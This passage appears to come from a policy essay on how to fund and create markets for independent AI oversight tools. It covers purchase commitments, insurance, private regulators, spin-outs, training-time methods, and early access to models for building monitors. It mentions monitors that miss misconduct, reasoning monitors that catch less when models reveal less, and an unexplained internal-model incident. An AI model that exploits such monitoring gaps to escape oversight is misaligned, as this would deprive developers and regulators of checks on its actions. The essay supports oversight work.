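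A government could also promise to buy a tool that does not yet exist. Donors have used such advance commitments to encourage vaccine development. Suppose a tool costs $60 million to develop, has a 30 percent chance of working, and would sell for $250 million if it worked. If the company that would build it sees only a 25 percent chance that AI developers will buy a working tool, its expected income is about $19 million, so it does not invest. A guaranteed purchase raises the expected income to $75 million, which is more than the development cost, and the government pays only if the tool works. But officials must define "works" before anyone has built the tool. If their test is too narrow, they may have to pay for a monitor that passes it but misses most real misconduct.

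Insurers could create demand for oversight tools by charging lower premiums to developers that use them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require explicit cover for AI risks from any frontier developer that sells to them. If a monitor cut the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 2 percent to 1 percent, the insurer's expected claims would fall by $5 million a year. The insurer could discount the premium by up to that amount, and the developer could spend the savings on the monitor.

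Insurers have only a weak incentive to promote tools that reduce the largest risks, because they pay only up to the policy limit. If a tool lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, it prevents $50 million of expected damage a year, but an insurer with a $500 million limit saves only $250,000 in expected claims. Insurers also have little experience from which to estimate either probability.

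### Private regulators, the British fund and spin-outs

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these companies but could choose which. Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, so they would have reason to develop or buy oversight tools. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did not achieve the required outcomes.

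Because disasters are rare, the government would find it hard to tell whether a private regulator was doing its job. If a strict regulator's client has a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster each year and a lenient one's client has a 1 percent chance, their chances of going ten years without a disaster are about 99 percent and 90 percent. The government could therefore learn very little from a clean record, and would need its own tests and reports of near misses. Ten or fewer large developers might also be too few to keep several private regulators in business.

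The British government has taken a more modest approach. Its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance proposed work on professional standards, skills and assessors' access to information, along with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The fund would provide about £21,000 per firm if it were divided equally among the 524 firms the government counted in the wider industry, but it could pay for useful prototypes if it went to a few research projects. Neither the roadmap nor the fund obliges a frontier developer to buy anything, so a company with a working prototype could still have no customers.

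Developers could also turn their own tools into independent products, as Anthropic did when it gave Petri to Meridian Labs. A spin-out starts with staff who know how to use the tool and software that already works on frontier models. The developer would lose those staff and any advantage the tool gave it over competitors. To become independent, the new company would need customers besides the developer, permission to change the tool and continued access to new models.

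### Oversight that is part of training

Developers can object that suppliers cannot sell an oversight method as a separate part if it works by shaping the model during training. Debate training, for example, needs settings tuned to each training run, so a critic that works for one developer may fail for another. Brundage and colleagues also warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, so even an excellent critic would not prove that the finished model was safe.

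Carmakers faced a similar problem and still bought from outsiders. The three-way converter worked only as part of a larger system, yet Volvo bought the main components from Engelhard and Bosch. Honda's low-emission engine was even less of a separate part, but Ford and Chrysler licensed it.

An outside AI company could similarly license a training method and send engineers to help install it. It could also sell training material, such as debates judged by experts, code with hidden bugs or a critic model for the developer to train further. OpenAI bought such material for an oversight method when it paid contractors to insert bugs into code for CriticGPT.

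Outside inventors may find it harder to get paid for a training method than to fit it into a developer's training. Anyone could buy a car and see whether its maker had copied Honda's engine, but a training method may leave no recognisable trace in the finished model, so its inventor could struggle to prove that a developer had used it without permission. AI researchers also publish many of their methods for free. Outsiders can still improve oversight in training, but an industry that depended on licence fees for these methods would be fragile. Paid installation, training data and monitors that run after training look like safer sources of income.

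### Keeping up with new models

AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* An outsider that has to wait for a model's release may finish its tool shortly before the developer replaces the model. If a tool arrives $L$ months after release and the model stays in use for $T$ months, the tool covers a share

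$$1-\frac{L}{T}$$

of the model's public life. A tool that takes four months to adapt covers only a third of a six-month life. If the developer gives the toolmaker access three months before release, the tool arrives after one month and covers 83 percent. Much of the delay therefore depends on when the developer grants access, and a rule could require earlier access.

How much work a new model creates for a toolmaker also depends on the type of tool. A monitor that reads commands may need little change, while a probe needs retraining. A monitor of written reasoning may catch less if the new model's reasoning reveals less, so the toolmaker would have to test it again on every important version. Developers have the same problem with their own tools.

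Earlier access would still not cover a model used only internally. A toolmaker with access three months before a planned release would never have seen the research model behind most of OpenAI's July incident. For such models, an outsider needs continuing access of the kind METR has at Anthropic. Until it gets that access, the developer's own tools are the only protection.

Still, an outsider can influence a rule without showing that its tool works on the newest model. In 1964, California's regulators needed only proof that devices existed, and once they had it, the carmakers found they could move faster. A toolmaker could show on a large open model that its monitor caught 95 percent of dangerous actions with few false alarms. Frontier developers might object that their models behave differently, as Ford objected that Engelhard had used unrealistically clean fuel. The regulator could then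 ask them to run the same test on their own models and publish the results. A developer that refused would have a weaker case that the standard was impossible to meet.

The strongest demonstration would come from a developer that used the tool on its own frontier model. A supplier has to persuade only one. If each of five developers independently has a 20 percent chance of adopting the tool, the chance that at least one will is

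$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%.$$

The true chance is probably lower, because developers share many reasons to refuse. But one adopter could have the same effect as Volvo's test cars in 1976. Competitors would have to explain why they could not do the same, and the supplier could point them to an existing customer.

This would work only if the adopter disclosed how well the tool performed and the supplier remained free to sell it to others. A developer could instead buy exclusive rights, or the whole company, as OpenAI bought Promptfoo. Competitors could then truthfully say they could not buy the tool. A regulator that wanted to base a standard on one developer's success would therefore need to secure licences for the others before the deadline.
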